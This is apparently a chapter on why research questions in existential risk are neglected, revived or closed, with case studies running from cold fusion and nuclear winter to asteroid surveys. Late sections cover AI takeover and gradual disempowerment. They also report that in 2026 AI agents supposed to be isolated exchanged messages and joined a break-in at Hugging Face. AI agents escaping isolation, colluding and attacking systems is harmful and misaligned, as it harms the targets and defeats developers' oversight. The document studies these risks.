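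MATS or a similar programme could find out whether training narrows people's interests. It could ask all applicants, including those it turns down, which questions they most want to study, and ask them again two years later. If the accepted applicants' answers had become much more alike than the answers of those who narrowly missed a place, the training or the jobs that followed would be the likely cause. If their answers were already alike when they applied, the narrowing would have happened earlier, on the forums or in the student groups they came from.

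## Disciplinary norms and shared assumptions

Most researchers learn which questions are worth asking long before they join a programme like MATS. A doctoral student in physics or economics learns techniques and theories, and also notices which ideas excite her supervisor and which make people at conferences change the subject. Currie thinks this training probably makes scientists more productive, because they share a purpose and understand each other easily. The training also makes it harder for them to think of ideas their teachers would find strange.

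Disciplinary norms can steer researchers away from a question even if nobody forbids it. If colleagues regard a scientist as an oddball for studying it, they may stop inviting her to conferences, and she then finds it harder to publish and win grants. Others see this and choose safer subjects.

### Reputation traps

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) describes an extreme case he calls a reputation trap, in which a subject's bad name spreads to anyone who looks at it with an open mind. Respectable scientists stay away, and those who keep working on it lose the standing to persuade anyone.

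Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had found signs of nuclear fusion near room temperature in palladium loaded with deuterium, a form of hydrogen. According to *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2025), most groups that tried to reproduce this failed, and within months scientists considered the claim disreputable as well as false. Price argues that the reasoning then became circular. Scientists ignored new positive results because they "knew" that cold fusion was pseudoscience, and they knew this because the early attempts had failed. But a failure to reproduce a result is always provisional, because later experiments could succeed.

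This is a little unfair to the sceptics, because there is a reason to doubt cold fusion that has nothing to do with reputation. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, points out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce.

Price's own predictions also turned out badly. In 2015 he was hopeful about Andrea Rossi, an engineer who claimed to have a reactor producing useful amounts of heat, and he expected the field to become mainstream soon. A year-long test did not convince Rossi's financial backers, who declined to pay him $89 million. Rossi sued them, and they settled in 2017. Price admits that neither the evidence from the case nor a later demonstration in Stockholm inspired much confidence. People who had dismissed Rossi without examining his claims seem to have been right about him. Cold fusion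 research has since received some government money in the United States and the European Union, so the trap has not blocked all funding, though the grants don't show that the effect is real.

Price's argument doesn't depend on cold fusion being real. He accepts that reputation traps are useful in ordinary science, because they stop researchers from reopening settled questions. He is concerned about cases where wrongly dismissing an idea would do great harm and wrongly taking it seriously would do little.

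Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 strange ideas on the edges of science and 10 are right. Scientists dismiss 99% of the wrong ideas and 60% of the right ones without reading them. They therefore dismiss about 980 wrong ideas and 6 right ones. Any particular dismissal has a 99.4% chance of being correct, but they still reject most of the right ideas. If a second look cost $1 million per idea and always gave the right answer, checking every dismissed idea would cost about $164 million for each right idea found. That would be far too much to pay for a slightly better battery, but well worth it for early warning of a pandemic that could kill millions.

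People who wrongly believe in cold fusion mostly waste money, but a government that wrongly believes a warning about a catastrophe might ban a useful technology or give itself emergency powers. So although Price makes a good case for investigating unlikely warnings, acting on them needs a separate argument.

Existential risk research had its own reputation problem. In 2012 Price told the astronomer Martin Rees that people considered some of the subjects they wanted a new Cambridge centre to study "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project was important. They and their co-founder Jaan Tallinn decided to counter this view with the reputations of Cambridge and their supporters. By 2023 the British prime minister was discussing existential risk with leaders of the AI industry, though nobody can say how much the centre contributed to this. The founders also hoped to help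 decide which neglected risks deserved attention and which could safely be ignored. People who can make a subject respectable have some power over who is admitted to a field, even if they use it to let more people in.

### Proposals that cross disciplines

A question can also be harder to fund simply because it falls between disciplines. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, tested this with all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. The programme covers basic research in every discipline, and the data included rejected proposals, which researchers seldom get to see.

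They adapted a measure from biodiversity research. Like the Rao-Stirling index, it gave higher scores to proposals that divided their work evenly among distant fields. Proposals with higher scores were less likely to be funded, even after allowing for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution. According to Nature Asia, the result also did not depend on the year or on how many fields a proposal listed.

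This doesn't prove that reviewers were biased, since projects that combine distant fields are harder to plan and some of the proposals may have been worse. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer suggests that reviewers from a single discipline may not know how to judge a project's plan for combining its parts. A climate modeller reviewing a study of grain traders can check the rainfall figures, but may not know whether the interviews are any good or how the team will connect the two.

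The funder's own figures look quite different. In *Interdisciplinary projects* (2017), an answer to a senator's question, the Australian Research Council explained that it had begun to let applicants label their proposals as interdisciplinary and had recruited more assessors with the right experience. In 2017, 18.5% of the labelled proposals succeeded, compared with 18.7% of all proposals. The labelled proposals made up 59% of the funded projects, so the others must have succeeded about 19.0% of the time, a gap of only half a percentage point.

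The council's figures do not show that it had solved the problem within a year. About three-fifths of applicants call their work interdisciplinary, so the label covers many projects that barely extend beyond one discipline. The 2016 study measured how far apart a proposal's fields were and covered one grant scheme, whereas the council's figures rely on the applicants' label and cover all its schemes. Proposals that combine the most distant fields could still be doing badly even if interdisciplinary proposals do fine on average.

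*Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025) reports a University of Michigan study that separates a paper's topic from the knowledge it draws on. Interdisciplinary knowledge was associated with success in publishing, but interdisciplinary topics were not. If this holds for existential risk, a computer scientist who borrows a method from psychology to study AI systems may have more success in publishing than someone who compares AI with nuclear war.

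### Worst-case climate research

Climate science is a large, well-established discipline, so a lack of researchers cannot explain its gaps. In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Florian Jehn and colleagues, including Luke Kemp, counted how often reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, mentioned different amounts of warming. They then compared the counts with how likely each amount was. The reports mentioned warming of 1.5°C and 2°C far more often than its likelihood would suggest, and warming of 3°C or more far less often.

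Suppose, for example, that warming of 3°C or more has a 40% chance and gets 10% of the mentions, while warming of 2°C or less has a 20% chance and gets 60%. The hotter range gets a quarter of the mentions its likelihood would justify and the cooler range gets three times what its likelihood would justify, so the cooler range gets twelve times as much attention relative to its likelihood.

Attention does not have to match likelihood. Governments adopted 1.5°C and 2°C as targets in the Paris Agreement of 2015, so they needed to know what meeting them would involve. But a risk manager would usually give the most damaging outcomes more attention than their likelihood alone would justify. The panel also summarises existing research, so its reports are only an indirect guide to what scientists study.

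In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and ten co-authors asked whether climate change could cause a mass extinction, how it might kill very large numbers of people, how it could set off chains of political and financial failure, and how to combine the answers with research on other global dangers. They thought scientists had avoided these questions partly because of the Paris targets and partly because of a professional habit of erring on the side of the least dramatic conclusion. Scientists are rarely embarrassed by an overcautious estimate, but they may be criticized for the rest of their careers if they predict a collapse that never comes.

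Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. In their view, the literature already relied too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and his co-authors answered that catastrophic risks were still neglected, plausible and safe to study.

Both sides could be right, because they are counting different things. A scenario describes what people emit, but warming also depends on how sensitive the climate is, so moderate emissions could cause severe warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected. A biologist can also use a very high emissions scenario to study a single species of fish without learning anything about famine or war. There may therefore be too many studies that use extreme emissions and too few that trace what extreme warming would do to societies. Kemp helped write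 both the count and the research agenda it supports, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the count with individual studies instead of the panel's reports.

### A balloon that never flew

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale, for instance by reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air. SPICE, a British project, planned to test a small part of one method by spraying a little water from a one-kilometre hose held up by a tethered balloon. A larger version might one day spread particles that reflect sunlight.

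In September 2011 the project's public funder postponed the test because the team had not discussed it enough with the public. More than 50 campaign groups signed a letter demanding that it stop. They saw the balloon as a symbol of a shift from cutting emissions to treating the symptoms. In May 2012 the team cancelled the test, citing the lack of rules for such research and a possible conflict of interest, since one investigator was involved in a patent application for the technology.

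In *Geoengineering Tensions*, Currie argues that the cancellation made geoengineering look like a bad bet to other scientists. The field was already unattractive because it is speculative, needs expensive outdoor tests, and combines several disciplines that each reward work on their own core problems. Now even a well-funded and respected team had been unable to run a test that only involved spraying water. Currie thinks that such pressures change who enters a field, even if they don't stop the research, and that a field with fewer kinds of people will probably do worse.

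He also describes how researchers have dropped the word "geoengineering". In 2015 a committee of the US National Academies recommended "climate intervention" instead, and a £10 million British centre that studies how crushed rock absorbs carbon calls its subject "climate change mitigation". There are good scientific reasons for the change, since the old word covered both mirrors in space and rock dust on fields, which have little in common. But the change also distances the research from the old word's bad reputation. This weakens the evidence that controversy stunted the research, because some of the work seems to have continued under other names, and a search for "geoengineering" would miss it.

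Currie thinks the new names give useful research a fair chance if the public exaggerates the danger, but otherwise help dangerous research avoid scrutiny. Atmospheric scientists can judge whether a field test is safe, but studying aerosols gives them no special knowledge about the main objection, which was that governments might use the technology as an excuse to keep burning coal.

The campaigners probably discouraged some research on the technology, but they also insisted on a political question that the engineers' training had not prepared them to ask. Researchers could have studied the technology and the political question together. They would have needed political scientists on the team from the start, which brings back the problem of funding distant disciplines.

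### The techno-utopian approach

Existential risk researchers come from many disciplines, so no single one decides what they may ask. They may still share assumptions that do the same job. Cremer and Kemp argue that most of the field's best-known work belongs to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which rests on three beliefs:

- transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable for humans to become, or give rise to, greatly enhanced beings;
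- total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so that adding happy people makes the world better;
- strong longtermism, the view that in at least some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

Cremer and Kemp object first to the definitions. Bostrom tied existential risk to the loss of a technologically advanced future. The philosopher Toby Ord later defined it more neutrally as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. He suggested that people first make the world safe and then spend a long time working out what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. They concede that a few outcomes, such as extinction or a nuclear winter, are bad on almost any view. Beyond those, they think the neutral wording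 hides value judgements that Bostrom at least made openly.

They also think these values are rare. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be an even smaller group. Of 760 World Transhumanist Association members surveyed in 2007, 90% were men.

Researchers' values matter most when they compare disasters that kill nearly everyone with disasters that kill everyone. Suppose a war would kill 99% of the world's 8 billion people and a pandemic would kill them all. If we count only people alive today, the pandemic is about 1% worse, because it kills 8 billion people rather than 7.92 billion. Now suppose the survivors of the war would eventually recover and ten million billion people would live in the future, a low estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite. The pandemic would then prevent more than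 a million future lives for every person it killed. Someone who counts future lives equally should put nearly all her money into preventing the pandemic unless the war is more than a million times as likely.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone knows enough about how societies recover to make such a sharp distinction. A war that kills 99% of people might also lead to extinction a century later. Even a 1% chance of this would raise the war's expected loss from less than a millionth of the pandemic's to about a hundredth.

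Their third objection is that the approach assesses hazards separately, by whether each could kill everyone. Ord, for example, concentrates on supervolcanoes, but a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it hit vital infrastructure and the damage spread. Someone who studied geoengineering and nuclear war separately would also miss how they interact. Spraying particles into the stratosphere may not look like a global threat on its own, but if a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for years, the warming it had been preventing would arrive very quickly.

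Cremer and Kemp suspect that researchers concentrate on hazards because they assume that dangerous technologies will arrive whatever anyone does. That assumption leaves only the choice of which technology to build first, and hardly anyone studies how to stop one. As a counterexample, they cite the 1976 convention against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed further research.

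Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, make a related criticism from international relations. They think existential risk research has taken ideas such as "humanity", "risk" and "security" for granted because it has had little contact with sociology and social theory. People who speak for humanity, for instance, may really be defending the interests of powerful states. They mainly respond to Nathan Sears's proposal to treat threats to humanity's survival as a matter of security. For them, the most dramatic sign so far of where an uncritical use of "security" may lead is an essay in which Bostrom considers worldwide surveillance as protection against very destructive technologies. Their criticism is a good reason to include political theorists when someone proposes emergency powers, but it is less clear how social theory would change an estimate of the danger from an asteroid.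 Hobson works at the same Cambridge centre as Kemp and cites the earlier paper, so the two critiques are not independent.

### How strong is the critique?

Cremer and Kemp show that the approach is influential by pointing to citations, popular books and sympathetic funders. But an assumption may be influential because its defenders argued for it well. Bostrom gave a clear reason why extinction differs from other disasters, and other philosophers have had two decades to refute it. The number of people who hold a view also doesn't show whether it is right, as Cremer and Kemp accept. They argue that relying on one unusual view is dangerous when nobody knows which moral theory is correct.

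People who already find an argument convincing are more likely to join the field and get its funding, so it is hard to tell whether the field accepts an argument because it is good. One could show the arguments and the best replies to people with no connection to the field and see how many change their minds. Cremer and Kemp mention surveys in which the public's views on extinction partly overlapped with experts' views, but the answers depended heavily on how researchers framed the questions.

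A more damaging objection is that much of the field's work doesn't depend on the disputed values. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify a great deal of research on any ordinary view of ethics. Someone who rejects transhumanism should still be very worried about AI if they think it has a 1% chance of causing extinction. For A, the dispute is therefore mostly about the probability. Cremer and Kemp criticise the estimates, including Ord's figure of one in six for an existential catastrophe this century, because they think precise numbers make personal judgements look scientific. That criticism would apply equally to estimates from a researcher with conventional values.

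The "approach" also combines several positions. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that not every publication that uses it explicitly supports all of them, although they think the most widely read ones adopt much of it. A critic can therefore refute transhumanism without addressing the views of a researcher who simply doesn't want people to die, and that researcher can ignore the critique because it describes someone else's views. It would be more useful to list which conclusions depend on which assumption, as the example of the war and the pandemic does for future lives.

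Their complaint that researchers rarely consider stopping a technology is now less accurate than their other criticisms. People in the field argue openly about the option, and by 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was supporting PauseAI's campaign for a halt. This does not show that stopping is feasible. Weather weapons are not a very encouraging precedent, since armies may have given them up easily because they were not much use.

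Price, Cremer and Kemp all want the field to be more open, but in different ways. Price wants researchers to look at even far-fetched dangers, because missing a real one could be disastrous. Cremer and Kemp want to consider a plausibility test that would keep money and attention away from fictional dangers, and they complain that AI gets priority over climate change, for which there is much more evidence. A strict test in 2005 would probably have excluded AI, but with no test at all, researchers would have to take seriously any story with enough lives at stake. A reasonable compromise is to give almost any idea a cheap first look, as Price wants, and to demand much better evidence before it gets a large share of the budget.

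### AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers on AI ethics and AI safety often study the same systems, but they seldom write papers together. As Roytburg and Miller found in 2025, 83.1% of collaborations stay within one of the two camps. This figure means little without knowing how many would do so by chance. If s is one camp's share of the researchers and people chose partners at random, the proportion of pairs within a camp would be

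s² + (1 − s)²

which is 50% for two camps of equal size. Silva's count of conference papers had about one safety paper for every two on ethics. If the numbers of researchers were similar, chance would keep about 55% of pairs within a camp. One camp would need about 91% of all the researchers for chance alone to produce 83.1%. The separation is therefore real, though people in any two specialities prefer to work with their own kind, and a fair comparison would be with another pair, such as computer vision and language processing.

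Separation between fields can be sensible. Heart surgeons and epidemiologists rarely work together, but they divide the work and share results, so surgeons know that smoking matters and epidemiologists know what surgery can do. The separate literature on nuclear war may be partly like this, as long as people who compare risks read it. A division of labour becomes a barrier when a question needs two fields and neither sees it as its own, or when people who try to work on it lose standing with their colleagues.

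Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide whose benefit claims to investigate, and the system scores higher when fewer of its decisions are overturned on appeal. It learns to pick people who seldom appeal, many of whom are poor or speak the language badly. An ethics researcher would recognise discrimination and might recommend more representative training data, but this would not help much because the system would still score higher by choosing people who seldom appeal. A safety researcher would recognise that the system was exploiting a flaw in its score and might design a better one. But she might test it only on a benchmark and never find out whether the same people were still suffering. Together they could correct the score and check the result with the people affected.

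Safety researchers would gain a lot from partnerships with ethics researchers, since Silva found that ethics papers include studies of people almost ten times as often as safety papers do. Ethics researchers would gain methods for finding out why a system behaves as it does.

The barrier between the camps does not appear to be a full reputation trap. Many authors in Roytburg and Miller's data had used keywords from both camps, which would be unlikely if working on the other camp's topics ruined careers. Researchers seem to borrow the other camp's topics more often than they work with its members, so they can end up trying to solve problems that someone in the other camp already understands.

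Most of the existing links between the two fields come from only about 320 papers. This would be normal if their authors were well-paid specialists in connecting the fields. If they are mostly young researchers who will need a job in one field or the other, many of the links could disappear within a few years. Researchers could find out by following these authors over time and asking those who stopped why they did. The interviews would help separate authors who ran out of joint questions, and so lost nothing, from those who met a barrier, such as a hiring committee that told them to choose one field.

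## How neglected questions return, and which should close

A question that nearly everyone has stopped working on can come back when researchers get better tools, when the people who discouraged newcomers retire or die, when someone states the problem in a new way, or when a disaster makes an old worry look urgent. Not every question deserves to return, though, and a field with limited money also needs to be able to close some questions.

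### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight around the world. Part of the background was research on dinosaurs. According to a history by the American Institute of Physics, scientists came to think that the dinosaurs had died out suddenly, which suggested that a spoiled atmosphere might one day wipe out humans too. In 1981 Paul Crutzen, a Dutch scientist interested in fine particles in the air, began studying how nuclear bombs would affect the climate. The next year he and John Birks published a paper on smoke from the fires the bombs would start, but they did not estimate how cold it would get.

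Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues made that estimate in 1983. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) explains that their main scenario was a 5,000-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In their model, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month and stayed below average for 300 days. Critics pointed out that the model had only one dimension and dealt poorly with rain, which would wash out some of the smoke. Over the next eight years, more than 25 researchers in four countries carried out eleven comprehensive studies. Many found less cooling, but most still found serious effects around the world.

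The argument soon became political, and each side used nuclear winter to support what it already wanted. Sagan wanted the world's arsenals to shrink below a threshold he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and opponents suspected him of using the science to promote disarmament. President Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of missile defence, and the Soviet government cited it against the American idea of a limited nuclear war.

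The number of publications on nuclear winter peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987, and dropped to almost nothing in 1994. Nobody had refuted the main claim, and the evidence was getting better. The models of the early 1990s included the oceans and still predicted that land would cool by 10 to 20°C. Scouras and colleagues mainly blame the end of the Cold War for the decline, along with impractical policy proposals, the mixture of science and politics, and uncertainties that were hard to resolve.

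The question of nuclear winter returned in 2007. Several of the scientists involved credit progress in computing and climate modelling (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*). Researchers in the 1980s could run one of their models for only 40 days, which is too short to show whether the cold would last until the next harvest. The new models linked the air to the land and oceans and could simulate the climate for years. The researchers also had a new scenario to study, a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. The table gives the main results that Scouras and colleagues describe.

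| Year | War | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | United States and Soviet Union | Land at about −20°C after a month |
| 2007 | A similarly large war | Global cooling of 7 to 8°C, and 45% less rain and snow, for years |
| 2007 | India and Pakistan | Global cooling of 1.25°C for years, and 10% less rain and snow |
| 2014 | India and Pakistan | Cooling of 1.1°C in the first year, reaching 1.6°C after five years |
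| 2018 (Los Alamos) | India and Pakistan | Modest changes for a few years, and no nuclear winter |
| 2020 (Livermore) | India and Pakistan | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but for less time than in the 2014 study |

The 2018 study's result differs from the others. Its researchers, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, used the same war scenario and climate model as the 2014 team, but in their simulation much less smoke reached the stratosphere, which accounts for the difference. Smoke that high is above the rain and can stay there for years. Members of the 2014 team replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a crowded city, which would have more to burn and might produce a firestorm.

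A large part of the dispute is therefore about how much fuel Indian and Pakistani cities contain and how it burns. This is progress, even though the two sides still disagree, because researchers can survey buildings and study large fires but cannot test a nuclear war.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains the dispute differently. He notes that most scientists at universities and civilian agencies expect severe cooling, while most at the weapons laboratories doubt it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a policy that severe cooling would discredit, because threatening a first strike makes little sense if the strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests. He also complains that the laboratories do not work with the university scientists.

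His explanation is partly persuasive, but some of the evidence doesn't fit it. Livermore is a weapons laboratory too, and its 2020 study found a larger effect than Los Alamos did. Scouras and colleagues' notes also show that in the 1980s the Department of Energy and the Defense Nuclear Agency paid for some of the studies that agreed with the early, severe predictions. An employer's interests may affect which questions scientists ask and which doubts they emphasise, without determining what they find.

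The revival also brought in food researchers. Once climate models could supply several years of temperatures and rainfall, crop researchers could estimate harvests. According to Ross, one study suggested that a war between India and Pakistan would significantly reduce rice production in China for a decade. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the work on food, fisheries and the economy but never funded ALLFED's work on feeding people after such a war, so a donor can evidently fund research on a danger without funding research on living through it.

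### What the National Academies did not know

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review that Congress requested. The committee followed the steps from the choice of targets through fires, smoke, climate and ecosystems to food and society, and listed what scientists do not know at each one. It found the largest gaps in research on fires and their smoke, and on how people would respond. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout.

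The committee also thought many older studies had assumed wars that no longer match the world's arsenals. Some had used tens of thousands of warheads, or assumed that a country would fire everything it had, when it would more likely fire about half. The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one.

Uncertainty compounds quickly from step to step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best estimate for a war is 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. The amount of fuel that burns and the fraction that turns into soot could each be half or double their estimates, and the share that rises high enough could be a third or three times its estimate. If all three are at their lowest, the true figure is 5 ÷ (2 × 2 × 3), or about 0.4 million tonnes. If all three are at their highest, it is 60 million tonnes, which exceeds one of the amounts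 researchers have used for a war between the United States and Russia. The three errors are unlikely to all go the same way, but a team could easily get a mild result or a terrible one without making an obvious mistake.

The committee therefore wanted several teams to run their models with the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. If the models produce similar results from the same smoke, the dispute is about the fires that produce it. The committee did not rank its recommendations, which makes the report less useful to a funder who can afford only one. Ross expects a United Nations panel to publish its own study in 2027, the UN's first since 1988.

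Better tools do not fully explain why scientists returned to nuclear winter. *Nuclear winter*, an essay on the science and politics of the 1980s debate, lists funding, possible applications and ideas common in society among the reasons the subject first became a priority. Ross thinks international crises, not new methods, made it important again after 2017. The better models have not changed much in government. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) concluded that the possibility of nuclear winter has had very little effect, if any, on American nuclear strategy. Robock and colleagues make a much bolder claim in their title about the fear of nuclear winter, but Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that this fear caused the arms reductions of the 1980s.

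### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They started with 12,935 elite scientists, chosen for their grants, citations, patents or prizes, and found 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61.

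The economists took each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used software to find other papers on the same subject. The software compared the papers' words and subject labels and ignored who had cited or worked with whom. Each set of related papers counted as a small subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields. The economists then found 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive, matching them by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the scientist's age. If the two groups of subfields followed similar trends until the death and then diverged, the death was probably the reason.

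The scientist's death changed who wrote the papers much more than how many there were. Papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, these changes imply an overall increase of just over 5%. This is close to the 5.2% that Azoulay and colleagues estimated, an increase too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

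The new authors were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its main topics but drew on newer research from elsewhere and seldom built on the dead scientist's work. Their papers were also unusually good, if citations are a fair guide. The number of outsiders' papers among the most-cited 1% in all of biomedicine rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed.

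Few of the dead scientists could have kept rivals out directly. Only three had recently sat on the panels that judge grant proposals at the National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge someone so eminent. Entry rose by about 13% when the scientist who died had more citations than the median, and by about 4% when they had fewer. The increase also seemed smaller in close-knit subfields and where former co-authors controlled grants, but some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

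But Planck's remark is only partly right. The deaths seem to have made room for different approaches to the same problems, but the outsiders did not generally overturn what the subfield believed. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept a revolutionary theory.

Existential risk research might not recover in this way. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 academics in 2015, so when a leader died, many people nearby had laboratories and grants. A few authors write much of the work on food after a catastrophe, and if one of them died, there might be nobody ready to take over. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure.

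Nuclear winter research also shows that a field's veterans can be useful. Several of the scientists who revived the subject in 2007 had worked on it in the 1980s, and if they had moved permanently to other subjects, perhaps nobody would have used the better computers to study it. A field can bring in newcomers and keep its veterans. It could fund outsiders to work on a famous researcher's problem without asking for her approval, and continue to fund her too.

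### Losing control without a takeover

Discussions of AI risk have often centred on one decisive event, such as an AI system escaping its developers and seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any such event. An earlier paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh made a related argument about what she calls accumulative AI risk. Paul Christiano had already described a slow loss of control in 2019, but the two later papers stated it as a problem that people could study directly.

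Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill nearly all of these roles more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to rely on people less, and people lose some of their ability to object. For example, if a government got 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike would quickly force it to negotiate. If taxes on wages supplied only 5% and taxes on automated companies supplied most of the rest, the same strike would put little pressure on it.

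These changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers could lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' work might not resist. People could still vote, but AI systems might write most of what they read and most of the advice their representatives receive. This could happen even if no AI system were hostile and each did exactly what its owner asked.

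Kasirzadeh focuses more on fragility. She describes AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption that are each survivable but gradually weaken a society until it cannot withstand another shock. In an invented example, a society starts with 100 units of capacity to cope. Each disruption removes 10 units, and the society restores 8 before the next one. After 20 rounds of disruption and repair, it has 60 units left. A crisis that takes away 30 would now leave it with 30, but would have left it with 70 at the start. If the society collapses below 40, investigators might blame the final crisis and miss the 20 disruptions that made it fatal.

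An obvious objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment is that capable, loyal AI advisers would help people notice that they were losing influence and stop it. The best reply is that people can each act sensibly and still get a result that nobody wants. A company that keeps its human managers out of principle may lose to one that does not, and an honest adviser would tell it so. This reply assumes that competition is too strong for governments to restrain, which is not certain. Governments have restrained child labour and many kinds of pollution, though usually when voters could still make them do it.

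Critics can also say that people might keep control by owning the machines, just as a pensioner who does no work still has influence because the law protects her savings. But that control would depend on the state continuing to protect owners who contribute nothing else, and many people own very little.

The most important objection for research is that both ideas are hard to test. Almost any bad news about politics or jobs could count as a sign of disempowerment, and a theory that fits any outcome can't predict which one will happen. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing measures in advance, such as the share of public revenue that comes from wages or how often officials overrule an AI system's advice, and by stating what change would count against the theory. It is also unclear whether a slow loss of influence would be permanent, which it must be to count as an existential risk.

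Nobody seems to have counted the work that followed. Hardly any of the AI safety papers in Silva's count were about governance or forecasting, so technical conferences have probably published very little on either idea. But many economists and political scientists already study automation, lobbying and the decline of democracies without using the new terms. The restatement may do most good by giving them a reason to talk to AI safety researchers. It also gives AI ethics and AI safety researchers a shared problem, because the smaller harms that ethics researchers study are the ones that accumulate in Kasirzadeh's account.

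### Pandemics, chatbots and break-ins

Outside events can change research much faster than arguments can. In 2020, COVID-19 seems to have drawn existential risk researchers away from their usual subjects. The same thing happened on a much larger scale in the life sciences, where the number of papers on COVID-19 rose rapidly and the number on every other topic fell, according to a study that Jehn and colleagues cite. A pandemic needs research immediately, before anyone can train more researchers.

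The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let millions of people try a language model for themselves, and it let researchers study failures that had barely existed before, such as users talking a chatbot out of its safety rules. The yearly number of AI safety papers in Silva's count increased eightfold between 2023 and 2025. Other causes, including better models and more money, also contributed to this growth.

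The number of papers on machine translation has held steady, so at least some older subjects kept their researchers. ChatGPT therefore seems to have brought new people into AI research more than it drew them away from older subjects. Nobody seems to have checked this by tracking individual researchers. Someone who studied how robots could explore safely in 2021 may well be testing chatbots now, and if a student had taken her place, a count of papers would not show the change.

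The security incidents of summer 2026 are too recent to have led to much published research. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Two years earlier, Delaney, Guest and Williams had predicted that AI companies would neglect the safety problems that arise when many AI systems interact, but the embarrassment of these incidents now gives the companies a reason to study those problems.

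This is a gain, but incidents draw attention mainly to the kinds of danger that produce them. A break-in has a date, a victim and a log that investigators can read, while a gradual loss of influence has none of these. If companies and governments hire people mainly to prevent the next break-in, slower problems could get a smaller share of attention even as the field grows. The same people may also have to investigate the attack, rewrite the tests and continue their research. If so, the effect would be more like that of the pandemic for a while.

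### How the question of large asteroids closed

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. By 2011 astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or about 93%, and none of the 911 was going to hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

The astronomers could estimate how many large asteroids they were missing. If a new telescope searches independently and 93 of every 100 large asteroids it sees are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 93% complete. This works only if the missing asteroids are no harder to see than the others. Dark asteroids reflect little sunlight, so an infrared space telescope was a useful check because it detects their heat.

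Finding an asteroid can show that people need not worry about it, even though it does not make the asteroid less likely to hit the Earth. A large asteroid hits roughly once in 500,000 years, which gives a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century before anyone looks. If astronomers have found 95% of them and none is on course to hit, only the undiscovered 5% still pose a risk. The remaining chance is about 0.05 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 100,000 per century. This rough calculation shows why a successful search can be a good reason to spend less on a hazard.

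The search for large asteroids is therefore nearly finished, but related questions remain. Astronomers have found fewer than half of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which are large enough to destroy a region. Comets from the far edge of the solar system could arrive with little warning. Someone has to keep tracking the known objects, which costs much less than finding them and needs fewer new ideas. The question about large asteroids closed well because researchers agreed on what to look for, could tell how many they had missed, and did not assume the answer applied to all objects.

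### Good and bad reasons to keep a question open

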